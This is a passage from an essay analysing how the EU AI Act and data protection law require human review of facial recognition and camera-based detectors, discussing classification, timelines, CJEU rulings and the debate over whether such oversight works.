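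The clause on automation bias offers limited protection, because warning people about a bias doesn't remove it, as the face-matching experiment with on-screen labels showed. A provider might claim to satisfy the clause with a paragraph in the manual. But Article 14 also requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could cite that word to ask how many false alerts the reviewers catch.

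### Two people for each facial match

Facial recognition has an extra rule. The deployer may not take any action or make any decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Approaching a man in the street to ask his name would presumably count as an action, so a second reviewer in a control room would have to judge the same pair of faces within seconds, before the man disappeared.

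"Separately" ought to mean that the second person doesn't know the first one's answer, but Article 14 doesn't explicitly require this. A police force might argue that a second officer who clicks "agree" below a colleague's name has verified the match separately, although the second click would add little protection.

This rule has a very wide exception. EU or national law can waive it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate. Since the police are the obvious users of watchlist cameras, a country could exempt most of the reviewers the rule would otherwise cover. A shop could not use this exception, though data protection law may well forbid it to scan customers' faces at all.

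### Instructions, training and the right to an explanation

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (RGPD, *Article 13*). The instructions for use must cover the system's measured accuracy, the conditions that could reduce it and the human oversight arrangements. They must also give accuracy for particular groups of people where appropriate, and information that helps explain the output where applicable.

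A reviewer won't read a manual while somebody is walking away from a camera, so the deployer would have to reduce it to a page with the current threshold, the size of the watchlist and a few pictures of past false alerts. The deployer should also add its own figures, because results on the street can differ greatly from laboratory tests, as they did in London.

Article 26 requires the deployer to ensure that its overseers have competence, training and authority, and to support them, according to *EU AI Act human oversight*. Tests of Australian passport staff showed that years of service are poor evidence of competence with faces, so a police force would have to test its reviewers to show that they were competent. Authority also depends partly on working conditions, because a contractor who expects a reprimand for rejecting too many flags doesn't really have it.

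Under Article 86, a person subject to a decision based on the output of most high-risk systems can ask the deployer for an explanation. This right applies if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If a man were stopped after a false match, a useful explanation would say that software had compared his face with a watchlist and that two officers had then compared the two images. It would also say what the officers had relied on, but would not need to list the features that raised his score.

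Even this answer could be hard to give. In a case like Shaun Thompson's, explaining the match properly would reveal that the police were looking for his brother. Article 86 allows EU and national law to restrict the right, and police forces will probably often rely on such restrictions.

### Which detectors are high-risk

Gornet and Maxwell thought that phone and seat-belt detectors fell outside the high-risk list in the 2021 draft of the Act. The final list, Annex III, covers eight areas, including biometrics and law enforcement, and a system is high-risk under it only if its use is listed. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) supports their reading, giving software that checks for smartphone use while driving as an example outside the list. The guidelines do not mention seat belts, but their examples are not exhaustive,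 and a seat-belt detector does the same job as a phone detector.

| System | Position in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Phone, helmet, speed and red-light cameras | Not high-risk |
| Number-plate readers that look for particular vehicles | Not high-risk |
| Detection of weapons or suspicious parcels | Not high-risk |
| Detection of running, raised arms or a fighting stance | Not high-risk |
| Estimates of crowd density | Not high-risk, unless the software also tries to recognize emotions such as anger |
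| Comparing a traveller's face with the photograph in their own passport | Not high-risk |
| Comparing passers-by with a watchlist | High-risk, or prohibited |

These guidelines are a draft and not binding. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance company's guide, says the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

The Commission explains that the law-enforcement entries mostly concern AI applied directly to people or capable of materially influencing decisions. This is an odd reason to leave out a phone-detection camera, because the camera examines drivers and determines whose photographs an officer will see. A better reason is that no entry in Annex III clearly describes it. The camera doesn't assess the reliability of evidence or predict reoffending. One could argue that it profiles drivers, since it uses personal data to assess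 their behaviour, but the Commission evidently disagrees. The entry on road traffic covers software with a direct safety function, such as controlling traffic lights, and a camera that helps to issue fines has no such function.

The European Commission says that a system's classification depends on its purpose and that adding a human check cannot change it, so phone cameras are off the high-risk list because of their purpose, not because of human review. A company selling facial recognition therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules by promising that an officer will look at every match. It could claim an exemption for a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but it would have to show that the task fits that description, and no system that profiles people qualifies.

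A system can fall outside the high-risk group even if its false alarms can cause serious harm. A gun detector like the one in Baltimore County would not be high-risk in Europe, even though an alert there ended with armed police handcuffing a student. It might be high-risk if it also dispatched the police or prioritized alerts for them, because Annex III has a separate entry for emergency services.

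The smart video tested in Paris would also fall outside the list. According to the draft, searching for a bag's owner by the colour of a jacket would not count as biometric, but comparing a person's gait or build with profiles in a database could. If the final version keeps these readings, the operators who judge alerts about abandoned bags and weapons will have no right under Article 26 to training or support.

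### When the rules apply

An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. Articles 13, 14 and 26 will now apply to systems listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026. They will apply to AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

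Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly after it, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). But systems intended for public authorities must comply even without such a change, by August 2030 according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A police force that installed facial recognition in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before having to meet the rules on oversight.

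The amendment did not postpone Article 86. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the article that defines them, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

The Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes that the Act lists. Even in these cases, they may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the software's output.

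### When human review counts under data protection law

The detectors outside Annex III still process personal data, because a photograph of a driver with a readable number plate identifies somebody. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. For police work on criminal offences, Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires countries to prohibit such decisions when they harm the person, unless a law authorizes them and gives at least a right to human intervention. The country and the authority can determine which of the two applies to a traffic fine.

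A decision still falls under these rules if a reviewer merely presses a button. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection authorities, wrote in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must be able to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Even an attentive reviewer of a bus-lane flag might fail this test if they see the car but no sign or map.

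The Court of Justice went further in case C-634/21, decided in December 2023. A German credit agency, SCHUFA, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the lender could not explain a calculation that the agency did not disclose.

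A driver could try the same argument if officers confirmed nearly every flag. It would be harder to make than it is for a credit score, because an officer can check the photograph but a lender can't check the score. The driver's case would be much stronger if the officers also confirmed most false alarms in a set of test images.

Case C-817/19, decided in June 2022, concerned software that checks airline passengers against police databases and against criteria meant to reveal terrorists and serious criminals. EU law requires a person to review each match before the police act on it. In 2018 and 2019, these reviews found that at least five out of six matches were wrong. The Court allowed the system only on strict conditions, several of which concern the reviewers. Governments must give reviewers clear and precise rules and objective criteria for checking a match, so that they work consistently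 and do not discriminate, and must keep records so that someone can later verify that the reviews were lawful.

The judgment is about the mass collection of travel data and does not directly govern roadside cameras, but its conditions are a sensible standard for them. The Dutch manual for officers specifies how much of a finger should be visible, which is the kind of written criterion the Court had in mind. The Dutch also delete every rejected picture, which fits the condition on records less well, although a log of decisions without the pictures would help a little.

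The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human control, and warned that such technology might be too opaque for anyone to understand why a passenger was flagged. A passenger cannot contest a suspicion that is never explained. Opacity matters less for a camera that detects drivers using phones, because the driver can contest the photograph itself.

### Whether the law can make people supervise algorithms

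Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect of them. He argues that the policies make matters worse because they make faulty systems look safe and let agencies and suppliers blame the employee reviewing the output. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and claims there is "no evidence" that human oversight "actually works".

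That is too strong, given how many false alarms reviewers in Queensland reject. Green's narrower claim fits the experiments on image reviewers better.

His point about blame needs qualifying for the AI Act, which places its duties on providers and deployers, not on individual reviewers. If a reviewer had no training and two seconds for each alert, the deployer would be in breach. An organisation may still blame the person who clicked "confirm", whose name will be in the log.

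Defenders of human oversight reply that people do better with suitable procedures and training. Some evidence supports procedures such as asking people to decide before they see the software's answer, but the evidence for training alone is mixed. Green also accepts oversight, provided that agencies show their form of it works before they use an algorithm. A defender who believes in tested procedures has little reason to object to that.

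The AI Act does not go that far. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), criticize it for asking providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, although much of that bias comes from how the system is designed and used. They suggest that technical standards should refer to current research on the problem and hold both providers and deployers to account. Under the Act, a system built to such standards is presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament, only one standard had appeared by October 2026, and it concerned quality management.

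Zocholl and colleagues, the Europol researchers, are more hopeful about explanations. They acknowledge that no current method is guaranteed to reflect fully how a model works and that explanations can encourage automation bias, but they argue that doing without explanations is riskier than developing them further. Their argument is persuasive for engineers who have to find out why a detector mistakes empty hands for phones, but the experiments so far give it much less support for reviewers. This distinction fits their own argument that needs differ strongly between uses and recipients. They also recommend teaching people about AI before giving them explanations of it. A regulator applying Article 14 could follow that advice by asking first for reviewers' training records and test results, and asking for heatmaps only where a provider can show that they help reviewers reject more false alerts.
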